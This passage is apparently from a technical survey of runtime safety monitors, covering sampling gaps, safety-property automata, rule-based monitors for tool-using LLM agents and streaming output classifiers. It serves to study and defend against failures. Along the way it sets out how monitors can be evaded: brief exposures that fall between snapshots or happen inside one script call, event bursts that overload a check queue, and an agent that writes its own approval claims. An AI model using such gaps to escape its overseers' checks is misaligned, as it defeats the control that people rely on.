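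The sampling interval can meet one of three conditions, listed here from strictest to loosest. One-transition adequacy allows a vehicle's safety level to change at most once between two samples. ≺₁-adequacy also allows unseen visits to a neighbouring level. Bad-adequacy requires only that the vehicle cannot pass through "bad" between two samples that both show "safe" or "safer".

With a sampling interval of 0.1 seconds, their software proved bad-adequacy for all four versions of a pedestrian crossing in under three minutes each, with vehicle speeds up to 10 metres per second. It proved ≺₁-adequacy for only one of the four. The proofs were harder for a car following another, and neither finished within an hour when the car in front could brake at 5 or 8 metres per second squared. Without a finished proof, the engineer has no guarantee that sampling every 0.1 seconds is adequate, though it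 may be.

The approach works because a car at 10 metres per second moves about a metre in 0.1 seconds. If the warning zone is wide enough, the car cannot cross it, become dangerous and return between two samples. A sharing setting has no such zone, since a single call changes it from private to public. A monitor that suspends each call before it runs is, in effect, adding a warning zone.

### Adaptive sampling and overhead budgets

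Many monitors vary their sampling rate, usually to save resources rather than to catch brief episodes. Mertz and Nunes designed a monitor that records fewer requests when the application slows down and more when it recovers. To keep the sample representative, it also skips requests of a type that is already overrepresented. For example, if requests to list a clinic's vets make up 19.5% of traffic but 19.8% of the sample, it skips the next one. In tests on five applications, its sampling error was 9–54% lower than that of the main alternative, which samples in inverse proportion to traffic, but its impact on performance was 1–6% higher.

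A representative sample gives a good picture of ordinary traffic. But an unsafe request that belongs to a common type gets no priority, and the monitor samples least when the system is under most strain. The alternative, to sample rarely used code more often, has a similar weakness. In an earlier review, *Tigris*, Mertz and Nunes (2021) point out that it covers all parts of a program but not all periods of time, so it may work poorly for symptoms that are unevenly spread over a run.

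A monitor could instead sample faster when something looks suspicious, which helps with episodes that build up gradually. But if one call starts an episode and the next ends it, the first suspicious sign is the episode itself, so the faster sampling begins too late.

Another approach fixes a budget for overhead. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, describe a technique that switches monitoring on and off so that it uses as much of its budget as possible without exceeding it. Suppose the monitor is on for u seconds in every cycle of C seconds and notices any unsafe state that overlaps with this time. For an episode of length d at a random point in the cycle,

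P(catch) = min(1, (d + u) / C)

Suppose a monitor can run only 5% of the time. If it runs for 3 seconds in every minute, its chance of catching a 40-second exposure is (3 + 40) / 60, or 72%. If it runs for 90 seconds in every half-hour, the chance is (90 + 40) / 1,800, or 7%. Many short periods of monitoring are therefore much better than a few long ones, provided that switching the monitor on and off adds little overhead.

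This advantage disappears if the monitor observes only events, such as the call that makes the file public, and never reads the current setting. The call takes almost no time, so the chance of observing it is about 5% in both cases. If a burst of events uses up the monitor's budget and switches it off, the chance is even lower for calls within that burst.

### Estimating what happened in a gap

When monitoring leaves gaps, a statistical model can estimate what happened in them. Bartocci and Grosu learn a hidden Markov model from complete traces. The model has states that an observer cannot see directly, probabilities of moving between them, and probabilities of the events each state produces. During a gap, the monitor uses the model to calculate how likely each state is, then uses the result to calculate the probability that the program has broken the rule.

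Their original algorithm often added more than ten times as much overhead as monitoring the events would have. A later version looks up results in a precomputed table, which requires knowing the likely gap lengths. Another version simulates many possible runs and keeps those that fit the later observations. It lets the engineer trade accuracy against time and memory. Researchers have also added low-overhead observations of part of the program's state at the end of each gap. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) includes this approach in its overview of the field.

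For a brief episode, such an observation may reveal almost nothing. Suppose that 1% of half-hour gaps contain a 40-second exposure, and that the monitor finds the file private at the end of a gap. An exposure would have been over by then with a probability of 97.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the gap contained one is now

(0.01 × 0.978) / (0.01 × 0.978 + 0.99) ≈ 0.98%

The clean snapshot lowered the estimate from 1% to 0.98%. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the model's assumption about how often exposures happen, so it may be useful for estimating the risk across many gaps but is little evidence about this one. Checking the time of the last change, or a counter of changes, would take as little effort and would show whether an exposure happened during this gap.

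The estimate can also be too low. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that these earlier methods do not estimate risk conservatively. If the training traces contained no exposure, the model may assign one a probability near zero.

Models of AI agents vary widely in quality. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes simple state machines that were learned from recorded runs and tested as monitors to predict which runs would fail. Their precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.9% on one set of coding tasks and 16.0% on another. Judging by the reported lift, the higher figure was only 1.02 times the share of runs that failed, which is the precision expected from flagging runs at random. These monitors did not fill gaps in observation or look for brief episodes, so the evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to trust a learned model to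 reconstruct what an agent did while unobserved.

### Do the guarantees hold for AI agents?

The longest safe sampling period depends on a fixed graph, which an AI agent does not have because its language model can choose almost any tool after any other. If every state-changing call can follow every other, the shortest path between two changes is the duration of the fastest call. Buffering would still require the engineer to record nearly every kind of change, because when every point in a graph is connected to every other, the smallest vertex cover contains all the points but one. The agent can also repeat calls without limit, so the practical answer is to keep a complete log.

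Few published measurements exist of the time between calls. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed 65 intervals in five debugging runs. The median was 1.53 seconds, 90% were no longer than 2.33 seconds and the longest was 15.87 seconds. If an agent made a file public in one call and private in the next, 1.53 seconds later, half-hourly snapshots would have a 0.085% chance of catching the exposure. It would take about 3,500 such exposures to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

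The sample is small and comes from a small, fast model working on small programs. Modgil expects larger models to be slower, and estimates that the time between actions varies by a factor of 10 to 100 across deployments of the same agent. A sampling interval chosen for an agent that waits for human approval could be far too long for one that does not. A guarantee would require knowing the length of the shortest possible episode, which cannot be determined from these figures.

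Monitors for agents often rely on violations lasting long enough to be checked more than once. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) calculates a detection rate for a monitor that checks a robot at regular intervals. It assumes one chance per violation, but adds that in practice a missed violation persists into later checks, so the monitor gets more chances. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a violation, and misses are independent, five checks have a 99.97% chance of detecting it. If an episode lasts 40 seconds and checks are 30 minutes apart, the chance that a check falls within the episode is 2.2%, so the detection rate is 80% × 2.2%, or 1.8%.

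Checks can also take too long. *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (Bartocci, 2013) shows that the sampling time in a network of devices depends on how long the devices need, in the worst case, to read their sensors, exchange messages and evaluate the rule. If an episode can be shorter than this total, the monitor cannot sample faster to catch it. A monitor that uses a language model to inspect an agent's work has a similar limit. *Cadence* (2026) notes that such monitors usually run periodically to control cost, and that a coding agent that keeps working during an inspection may cause an unrecoverable failure before the inspection ends.

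Counting calls instead of seconds solves part of the problem, because the chance of catching an exposure no longer depends on how fast the agent works. If a monitor reads the sharing setting after every k-th call, and the file is public at the end of each of m consecutive calls, that chance is min(1, m/k). In the original example, m is 2, so a check after every tenth call has a 20% chance of catching the exposure, and a check after every second call is certain to catch it.

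But an episode can also begin and end within one call. An agent with command-line access can run a script that makes the file public, waits for the conversion and makes the file private again before the call returns. A monitor that checks the setting after every call will then always find it private. To catch this episode, the monitor has to read the script before it runs or get the changes to the setting from the storage service's log.

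## How does a monitor detect the first breach of a written rule?

A monitor that receives every change to a file's sharing setting can detect a brief exposure as well as a long one, because a one-second exposure produces the same two events as a 40-second one. The monitor also needs a rule precise enough for a program to apply to each event, and a way to record that a breach has happened.

### Safety properties

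"No private file is ever public" is a safety property, a rule that some "bad thing" never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) credits the idea to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work and defines it formally. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. In the file example, that point is the call at 10:14:05. Even if the agent makes the file private again, the file will have been public during the run.

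An action that is harmless in itself can breach a rule because of what happened before it. Under "first come, first served", one of Alpern and Schneider's examples, serving a request is a breach only if an earlier request is still waiting. A monitor for such a rule has to remember part of the history.

### A monitor with two states

A monitor has to judge a run that has not finished. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts:

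- False, if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule.
- True, if every continuation would satisfy it.
- Undecided, in all other cases.

The monitor can be an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a fixed response to each event in each state. The rule about private files needs only two states, "no breach yet" and "breached". The automaton starts in "no breach yet", where the verdict is undecided, and stays there until a call makes a private file public. That call moves it to "breached", where the verdict is false, and it stays there whatever events follow.

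| Agent's call | Setting afterwards | Continuous check | Automaton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | private | safe | undecided |
| Set it to public (10:14:05) | public | unsafe | false |
| Send the link | public | unsafe | false |
| Set it back to private (10:14:45) | private | safe | false |
| Report to the user | private | safe | false |

The verdict on this rule can never be true, because the agent might publish the file in its next call. Other rules, such as "the file is not public before its owner approves", can reach all three verdicts. The verdict on that rule is undecided until the owner approves or the file becomes public. If approval comes first, the verdict becomes true and the monitor can stop checking, but if publication comes first, the verdict becomes false.

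Bauer and colleagues give a general method for building these monitors. It produces two automata. The first accepts a run while the run can still satisfy the rule, and the second accepts it while the run can still break the rule. If the first automaton rejects the run, the verdict is false, and if the second rejects it, the verdict is true. The combined monitor therefore reports a breach at the first event after which the run can no longer satisfy the rule. For a collection of common rule patterns, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

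When there are many files, the monitor must record which ones their owners have approved, so a fixed set of states is no longer enough. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses MonPoly, an existing monitor whose rule language can refer to "the same file" and to periods such as "within the last 24 hours". MonPoly's memory use can grow with the number of files.

### Latching and resetting

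No event leads out of "breached", so the alarm stays latched after the first breach and cannot signal later ones. If the agent exposes the file again at 16:00, the verdict is still false, and an operator dealing with the morning's alarm may not notice. A separate automaton for each file and each run reduces this problem. The monitor should also log every later breach and display the file's current setting beside the alarm, so the operator can tell whether the file is still public.

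The alarm also needs a reset, which only a person should be able to perform, and the record of the breach should remain afterward. The same applies to a false alarm, which would otherwise stay on indefinitely.

### How far from a breach?

The file is either private or public, but many physical conditions vary by degree. Signal temporal logic, which grew out of work Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published in 2004, is a language for rules about measurements that change over time, such as speed or distance. Checking a run against such a rule can produce a margin as well as a verdict. The margin is positive if the rule holds and negative if it does not, and its size shows how close the run came to the boundary.

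Suppose an automated car must always stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front. If x(t) is the gap at time t, the margin is

margin = minimum over t of [x(t) − 10]

A single unsafe instant is therefore enough for the monitor to report a breach, however long the car drove safely. The monitor takes the minimum score over the drive, much as a text monitor might take the maximum of a text's token scores, and with either method one faulty score is enough to cause a false alarm.

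A more tolerant rule could allow the gap to fall below 10 metres as long as it recovers in under two seconds. For each moment, the monitor finds the largest gap in the following two seconds, then takes the minimum of these values:

margin = minimum over t of { maximum over s from t to t + 2 of [x(s) − 10] }

The table applies both rules to two six-reading drives, with one reading per second.

| | Short dip | Longer dip |
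|---|---|---|
| Gap in metres | 14, 12, 9.5, 11, 15, 15 | 14, 12, 9.5, 9, 9.8, 15 |
| Average gap minus 10 | +2.75 | +1.55 |
| Margin, "always at least 10 metres" | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Margin, "recovers in under two seconds" | +2.0 | −0.2 |

Neither dip shows up in the average. The strict rule detects both at the third reading. The tolerant rule allows the short dip, and its tolerance delays detection of the longer one until the fifth reading, two seconds later.

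Such a tolerance would be a mistake for the private file. An agent would comply if it published the file and hid it again 1.53 seconds later, the median time between calls in Modgil's measurements. It would also comply if it kept the file public for 1.9 seconds out of every two, or 95% of the time.

A limit on the total share of time, such as "public less than 1% of the day", needs another kind of rule. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic temporal logic about the past cannot express a rate over a rolling window because it has no arithmetic.

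### Rules with no first breach

"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, not a safety property. Alpern and Schneider use this term for a property that any finite run can be continued to satisfy. However long a user has waited, the answer could still come next, so no finite run breaks the rule. A first-occurrence monitor would therefore never reach a verdict.

A deadline is the usual way to give a rule a definite moment of breach. The rule "every request is answered within 60 seconds" is breached when 60 seconds pass without an answer. No event occurs in the system at that moment, so a monitor that runs only when an event arrives also needs a timer to detect the breach.

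A monitor can check only part of some rules. In the rule "the file stays private until its owner approves, and the owner eventually approves", it can detect a breach of the first half, which is a safety property, but not of the second, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule of this kind combines a safety property and a liveness property. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), they show how to find the two parts from the structure of the rule's automaton, so an engineer can monitor the safety part and handle the rest another way.

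### Events that nobody recorded

Even a correctly built automaton can give the wrong verdict if its input is incomplete. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, observe that standard monitors treat a missing fact as false. Their example is a simulated rover inspecting a nuclear site, with a rule that it must not return to base unless it has detected gamma radiation. In one trace, the rover returns without a recorded gamma reading, so a standard monitor reports a breach. But if the sensor was broken, the rover may have been right to return.

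One proposal is to record "gamma present" and "gamma absent" as separate facts, so that a missing reading supports neither. For the file, the monitor would need to distinguish an unchanged setting from a lack of data from the storage service. Otherwise, it could miss a breach when the publication event is missing, or mistake a permitted publication for a breach when the approval record is missing.

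### Rule-based monitors for agents

Several research groups have built monitors of this kind for AI agents since 2025. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. For a bank transfer, the trigger is the transfer call, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement action is to ask the user. AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result arrives and at the end of the task.

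Wang and colleagues tested the system on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions covering 25 kinds of risk. The agent prepared code to run in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Wang and colleagues claim over 90%. The difference may come from 58 cases, across two kinds of risk, in which the rules flagged nothing. On inspection, the code in those cases did not contain the flaw, and excluding them gives 91.5%. Reviewers considered 17% of the flagged programs harmless. All the instructions were risky, so the test does not measure the false-alarm rate for ordinary programming.

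In a second test, with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. One rule blocked the final step of a plan to fill a mug and pour the water over a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

Writing the rules takes expertise, and using a language model to write them had mixed results. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules that caught 87.26% of the risky code. But some of the rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples, and one rule for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

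*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about the order of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. Its system, Agent-C, checks a tool call while the language model is still generating it. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to test whether the longer trace would still satisfy the rules. If not, it goes back and makes the model generate a different call. If the trace doesn't contain the information needed for the check, such as who owns an order, Agent-C can query the shop's database.

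In tests on retail and airline tasks, agents based on open-weight models complied with the rules 37.79% of the time without a guard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% follows largely from the design, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks its rules. Agent-C offers no protection if the developers forgot a rule or wrote it wrongly. The share of tasks completed within the rules is more informative. For an agent using Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, this share was 53.31% with Agent-C, 37.39% with AgentSpec and 25.52% without a guard. Making the model try again, as Agent-C does, therefore seems to work better than only stopping it.

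Later systems address how rules are written and tested, and where the automaton gets its facts. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language to check stored runs and to block calls during operation, so engineers can test a rule on old traces before enforcing it. *VIGIL* (2026) translates the written requirements of an agent's add-on skills into checkable rules and reports which events broke them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to security incidents. Its language model can propose an action but cannot supply the facts the monitor relies on. Otherwise, the agent could satisfy the condition "the owner has approved" simply by writing that the owner had approved. The example has only four runs, so it demonstrates the design but gives no detection rate.

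### Turning calls into events

The two-state automaton reacts to "make a private file public". A real storage service may offer many calls that do this, and someone has to list them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows how much depends on this step. Its five general rules require approval before risky types of action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside. The researchers used keywords to decide which calls belonged to each type.

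On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from calls that each look harmless, the rules flagged 347, or 71.8%. Three monitoring programs, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347, so the misses came from the rules and the classification of calls, not from faulty logic in the monitor. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the agent's data, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. For banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks also move money.

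Small mistakes in the keywords noticeably affected the results. The keyword "ack", meant to recognise approvals, also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The keywords also misclassified some calls that only read data. Correcting both errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

In the AgentDojo results, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, with a median lead of one call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is early enough only if the monitor suspends the call rather than reading the log afterwards. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

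### SafetyDrift

A monitor can warn of a breach early if some states often lead to one. *SafetyDrift* bases its predictions on a cumulative record of the agent's run. The record keeps the highest level reached for data and for tools, but the reversibility of only the latest action. Twelve rules convert this record into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Once a run reaches "violated", it stays there.

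The researchers used recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each other level in one step. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm when that chance exceeds a threshold. For example, an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step and otherwise stays at that level, so its chance of a violation within five steps is 1 − 0.93^5, or about 30%. The probabilities differ so much between types of task that the monitor uses a separate set for each type.

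On 72 test runs, the SafetyDrift monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs. Each SafetyDrift check took less than 0.001 milliseconds, compared with the 5 to 28 milliseconds the paper gives for Pro2Guard, a related system that also predicts violations from past runs.

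These results depend on what counts as a violation. The labels in the test come mostly from the same kind of tool-level rules that the monitor uses, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts its own classification. Those rules do not cover the contents of emails, so a run can count as a violation even if the agent reads customer records and emails a summary with all the personal details removed. The paper acknowledges that this may inflate the violation rate.

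The monitor also keeps the maximum of each part of its record separately, which loses the order of events. Without that order, it can't distinguish a leak from a harmless run. Suppose an agent fetches a public web page, reads a confidential file and then permanently deletes a temporary file. The record then contains network access, sensitive data and an irreversible action, which the published rules classify as a violation even though nothing confidential left the computer.

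The type of task alone predicts the labels almost as well as the monitor does. Across all 357 runs, the rules labelled 100 of 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs as violations, but only 6 of 157 runs in system administration and debugging. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, whatever the agent did, would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) before the first step and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). The comparison is not exact, because it uses all the runs instead of the 72 in the test, but it leaves little evidence that tracking the agent's actions improved the predictions. A better test would use tasks of one type in which about half the runs leak data, with labels from people who have read the messages.

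### Full coverage and sudden load

A monitor that checks every recorded event cannot miss an episode by checking at the wrong time, but its workload depends on the system it monitors.

Checking usually adds little load for an agent that makes one call at a time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, evaluating the checks took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose average run lasted 25.4 seconds. At one call every 1.53 seconds, checks of that length would take up about 0.2% of the time. The 2.83-millisecond average excludes enforcement, which can take far longer if a person or another language model has to review the action. At the 29.3% rate from AgentDojo, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would have to review nearly 3,000 of them.

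Bursts of events are harder to handle. Suppose an agent runs a script that changes the sharing settings of 10,000 files within a second, and the storage service reports each change. At 2.83 milliseconds per check, the monitor needs about 28 seconds to check them all. If the only private file is last in the queue, its exposure lasts about that long before the alarm. If the queue has a size limit and discards the excess, the monitor may never receive that event. Suspending each change until the monitor has checked it avoids both problems, but the agent has to wait. That delay is acceptable for a file conversion, but not for a car that has to brake.

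## Can unsafe text be caught while a model is writing it?

A monitor can pause a tool call and judge it before it takes effect, because the whole call is available at once. Most chatbots, however, display text as the model writes it, so the user sees the start of a dangerous sentence before a monitor can judge the whole sentence.

Suppose a model writes a 400-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and the only dangerous part is one sentence, tokens 101 to 120. The whole sentence is on the user's screen after 2.4 seconds. A monitor that waits for the full answer cannot flag it before 8 seconds, which leaves the user at least 5.6 seconds to copy the sentence. Deleting the answer at that point does not undo the exposure, just as making the exposed file private again does not.

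The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers based on Alibaba's Qwen models. It gives this delay as the reason for a streaming version that judges each token as the model produces it.

### Generate, score, release or stop

A streaming monitor repeats a short cycle:

1. The language model writes one or more tokens.
2. The monitor scores the answer so far, usually together with the user's prompt.
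3. If the score is below the threshold, the program releases the new tokens to the user and the model continues.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the program stops the model and discards any tokens it has not yet released.

Step 3 assumes a hold-back buffer, which stores tokens the model has written but the user cannot yet see. Without one, the user sees each token immediately, so stopping the model prevents only later tokens.

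To continue the example, suppose each check takes 15 milliseconds, and the monitor recognises the dangerous sentence once it has the first eight tokens. The model needs 20 milliseconds per token. If the program holds back each block of b tokens until it has checked the block, the first text appears later by

added wait = (b − 1) × 20 ms + 15 ms

| Check after every | Checks per answer | Added wait with a buffer | Unsafe tokens shown without a buffer | Unsafe tokens shown with a buffer |
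|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 400 | 15 ms | 8 | 7 |
| Batch of 10 tokens | 40 | 195 ms | 10 | 0 |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | 20 | 395 ms | 20 | 0 |
| Full response | 1 | 7,995 ms | 20 | 0 |

The wait mainly affects the start of the answer. After that, the display runs slightly behind the model, and the answer finishes only 15 milliseconds late.

Checking every token stops the text earliest, but seven unsafe tokens still get through because each passes its check before there is enough evidence against it. Checking in batches does better here partly because of where the dangerous sentence happened to start. If it had started at token 106, the batch ending at token 110 would have contained only five of its tokens, and the program would have released them.

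The program can avoid both problems by checking every token but releasing each one only after the next seven have also passed. The user then sees none of the dangerous sentence, and the added wait is 7 × 20 + 15 = 155 milliseconds. An engineer can therefore set the buffer length separately from the frequency of the checks. The buffer length should depend on how many tokens the monitor needs to recognise an unsafe passage.

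Slower checks can run while the model keeps writing. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that checks one sentence while the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. They simulated its delays by replaying responses that averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 chunks of about ten tokens, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to the total response time. Checking in parallel added 36 milliseconds at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens a second, because each check ended before the next chunk was ready. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the monitor fell behind and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

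These figures are for the end of the response. At 20 tokens a second, the user would also wait about half a second at the start while the model wrote the first chunk.

### Already unsafe, or about to be?

Streaming monitors differ in what they are designed to detect. Qwen3Guard's streaming version labels each token safe, unsafe or controversial, and its strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predict, Don't React* that Qwen3Guard's training data mark the earliest token at which a response has become unsafe. Everything before that token counts as safe, and everything from there on as unsafe or controversial.

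Their own monitor, StreamGuard, instead predicts how harmful the finished response is likely to be. An answer that begins "To get into the building unseen, first" contains no harmful instruction yet, but the next few words probably will. To train StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models each write four continuations of every unfinished response. A classifier then scored the 16 completed responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and the average became the training target. If 12 of them score 1 and four score 0, for example, the target is 0.75. In operation, StreamGuard estimates this average without writing any continuations.

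A forecast can still reflect an unsafe passage after the passage ends. The classifier scores the existing text together with each continuation, so a dangerous sentence should keep the forecast's target high even if harmless text follows.

Kavumba and colleagues compared the two monitors on 813 unsafe responses. An alarm counted only after a monitor gave two unsafe verdicts in a row, a simple persistence rule. The largest StreamGuard model raised the alarm on time for 92.6% of the responses, late for 2.5%, and not at all for 4.9%. For the Qwen3Guard model of the same size in strict mode, the figures were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. On harmless responses that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, the two had nearly equal false-alarm rates, 4.5% and 4.6%.

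The result depends more on how the trainers combine the 16 scores than on which of the two monitors they use. When they used the highest score instead of the average, so that one harmful continuation was enough to produce a high score, StreamGuard was on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. When they used the lowest score, it was on time in only 82.5% of cases, and false alarms fell to 4.1%.

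Other designs read the activations of the model that is writing the answer, as the probes for long prompts did. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network whose memory updates at every token. The new token largely replaces what was in memory when evidence of harm is strong, but the memory changes slowly when the evidence is weak. Generating 1,024 tokens took 23.10 seconds with Kelp and 22.68 seconds without it, a difference of about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

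*PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes a similar monitor that can update its memory at every token but compute a score only at every tenth. The next score then comes at most nine tokens after an unsafe token. This is less risky than taking snapshots, because an unsafe six-token passage between two scores still affects the memory. In the PGuard version without a memory, each score depends only on the activations at the scored token. An unsafe six-token passage then has only a 60% chance of containing a scored token, although the activations of later tokens may still partly reflect it.

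### What counts as a timely stop?

*NExT-Guard* (2026) describes a common rule for scoring streaming monitors, which counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time. This rule, first-occurrence detection, does not measure whether the alarm came before the user had read the harmful part. The main designs use quite different measures of success.

| Monitor | Tested by | What counts as success | Result |
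|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | Kavumba and colleagues | An alarm by the end of the sentence marked as unsafe | 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | Kavumba and colleagues | The same | 89.9% of the same responses |
| SentGuard | Yu and colleagues | An alarm within the first two sentences of the response | 90.5% of unsafe responses, averaged over five test sets |
| PGuard, with memory | *PGuard* | An alarm within the first 10% of the response | 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected |
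| Kelp | Li and colleagues | An alarm at any token | Harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 2.0% |

These percentages can be used to compare only the two monitors that Kavumba and colleagues tested on the same responses. In that test, an alarm on the last token of the unsafe sentence still counts as "on time", although without a buffer the user has already read nearly all of the sentence. An on-time alarm therefore does not mean that the user was protected. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end of the sentence as the cutoff because unsafe sentences usually begin with neutral words and the test set does not mark the exact token where the harm starts.

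The measures for SentGuard and PGuard count from the start of the response, so they do not show the detection delay. In the 400-token example, an alarm at token 108 would be prompt, but it would count as slow on both measures because it comes 27% of the way through the answer, in the sixth sentence. An alarm at token 30 would score excellently on both, even though the model had written nothing harmful by then.

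PGuard's figure also excludes the unsafe responses that PGuard missed. If a monitor detected 80% of unsafe responses, and flagged 86.3% of those within the first tenth, it would have flagged only 69% of all unsafe responses that early.

To evaluate Kelp, Li and colleagues replaced every flagged response with a refusal and counted the harmful responses that remained. This measures how many harmful responses the monitor detects, but a user watching the text appear might have read part of a response before the refusal replaced it. The result still gives a reason to treat a response as flagged once any of its tokens has been flagged. Under that rule, 2.0% of responses were harmful, compared with 3.1% when only a flag on the last token counted.

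These tests provide little evidence about brief unsafe passages in the middle of long, harmless answers, because the first sentence is the one marked as unsafe in 91% of the 813 responses. High rates of early detection may therefore partly reflect how early the harm begins. SentGuard's results are consistent with this. On a test set of ordinary chatbot answers, it detected 96.43% of unsafe responses by the first sentence and 98.34% by the second. On a set that includes the model's reasoning before its answer, those rates were 54.55% and 89.75%.

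### Are tokens too small to judge?

Yu and colleagues argue that token-level monitors classify fragments that carry too little meaning, which makes their outputs unstable and causes many false alarms. A full response carries enough meaning but arrives too late, so they think monitors should check each sentence. Developers of token-level monitors reply that checking every token makes it possible to stop the model earlier, and that a monitor with memory uses more than the latest fragment.

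Kelp's development provides evidence for both sides. Li and colleagues trained one version only to give the right verdict at the end of a response. On WildGuard, a widely used set of prompts, its F1 score was 0.84 when only the last token counted, but 0.51 when any flagged token counted as an alarm. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe responses detected, and a perfect score is 1. This version of Kelp's verdicts during the response were evidently much less reliable than its final one.

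They then changed the training so that the monitor had to rate the first ten tokens of every response as safe and give the last ten the label of the whole response. The training also penalised frequent changes of verdict and any fall in the score between the first ten tokens and the last ten. These changes raised the any-token F1 score to 0.83, while the last-token score stayed at about 0.85. The monitor still judged every token, so most of the instability came from its training rather than from judging one token at a time. Without a memory, the same training lowered the any-token score on this set from 0.50 to 0.41.

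This training treats harm as continuing to the end of the answer once it has begun. When an answer has one dangerous sentence in the middle, the monitor has to learn to keep its score high through the harmless text that follows, which makes latching part of the monitor itself. The rule for the first ten tokens discourages a very early alarm, even when the opening words are already harmful.

PGuard's developers measured stability as the share of flagged responses that contained 50 consecutive tokens with a risk score above 0.5. That share was about 93% with one type of memory and 60–69% without any memory. This measure doesn't show whether the flags were correct, because a false alarm can also produce a long run of high scores.

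The evidence on false alarms is mixed. Yu and colleagues ran the token-level (streaming) and full-response versions of Qwen3Guard on partial responses and counted a false alarm if a monitor flagged a safe response at any point. The token-level version had fewer false alarms on all five test sets, with rates of 3.80% against 5.16% on one and 12.59% against 45.39% on another. This does not support their claim that token-level monitoring is the problem, though the comparison puts the full-response version at a disadvantage because its developers did not design it for unfinished text. SentGuard had fewer false alarms than the token-level version on three of the sets and slightly more on the other two.

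Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *FreoStream* for the smallest Qwen3Guard models. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the streaming version led to wrongful refusals in an average of 28.37% of cases, compared with 17.09% for the version that judged the prompt with the full response. The 8-billion-parameter streaming model's rate on these sets was 11.41%. In *PGuard*, the same model wrongly flagged 0.45% of harmless responses on two other sets. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore depends on the test, and engineers have to measure it on their own traffic to know how often users will lose a harmless answer.

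### A sentence that looks unsafe until it ends

The sentence "Give your password to anyone who calls, and you will soon lose your account" is dangerous advice up to the comma, but the second half turns it into a warning.

A token-level monitor may stop the model at "Give your password to anyone who calls", even if the second half of the sentence would have made it safe. In the public file example, a latched alarm takes some of an operator's attention, but the agent can continue its work. When a latched alarm stops a model, the user loses the rest of the answer. Without a buffer, a false stop can also do harm, because the unsafe fragment is the last thing on the user's screen. A buffer that held the whole sentence would let the program discard the fragment or wait for the second half.

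Waiting for the end of a sentence solves only some of these cases. If the model writes "Give your password to anyone who calls. That is what the scammers are hoping for", the first sentence looks unsafe even when complete. The persistence rule in the StreamGuard test requires two unsafe verdicts in a row, which filters out a single stray token but not a misleading seven-word clause. Requiring more verdicts in a row would help, but it has the same drawback as a longer averaging window.

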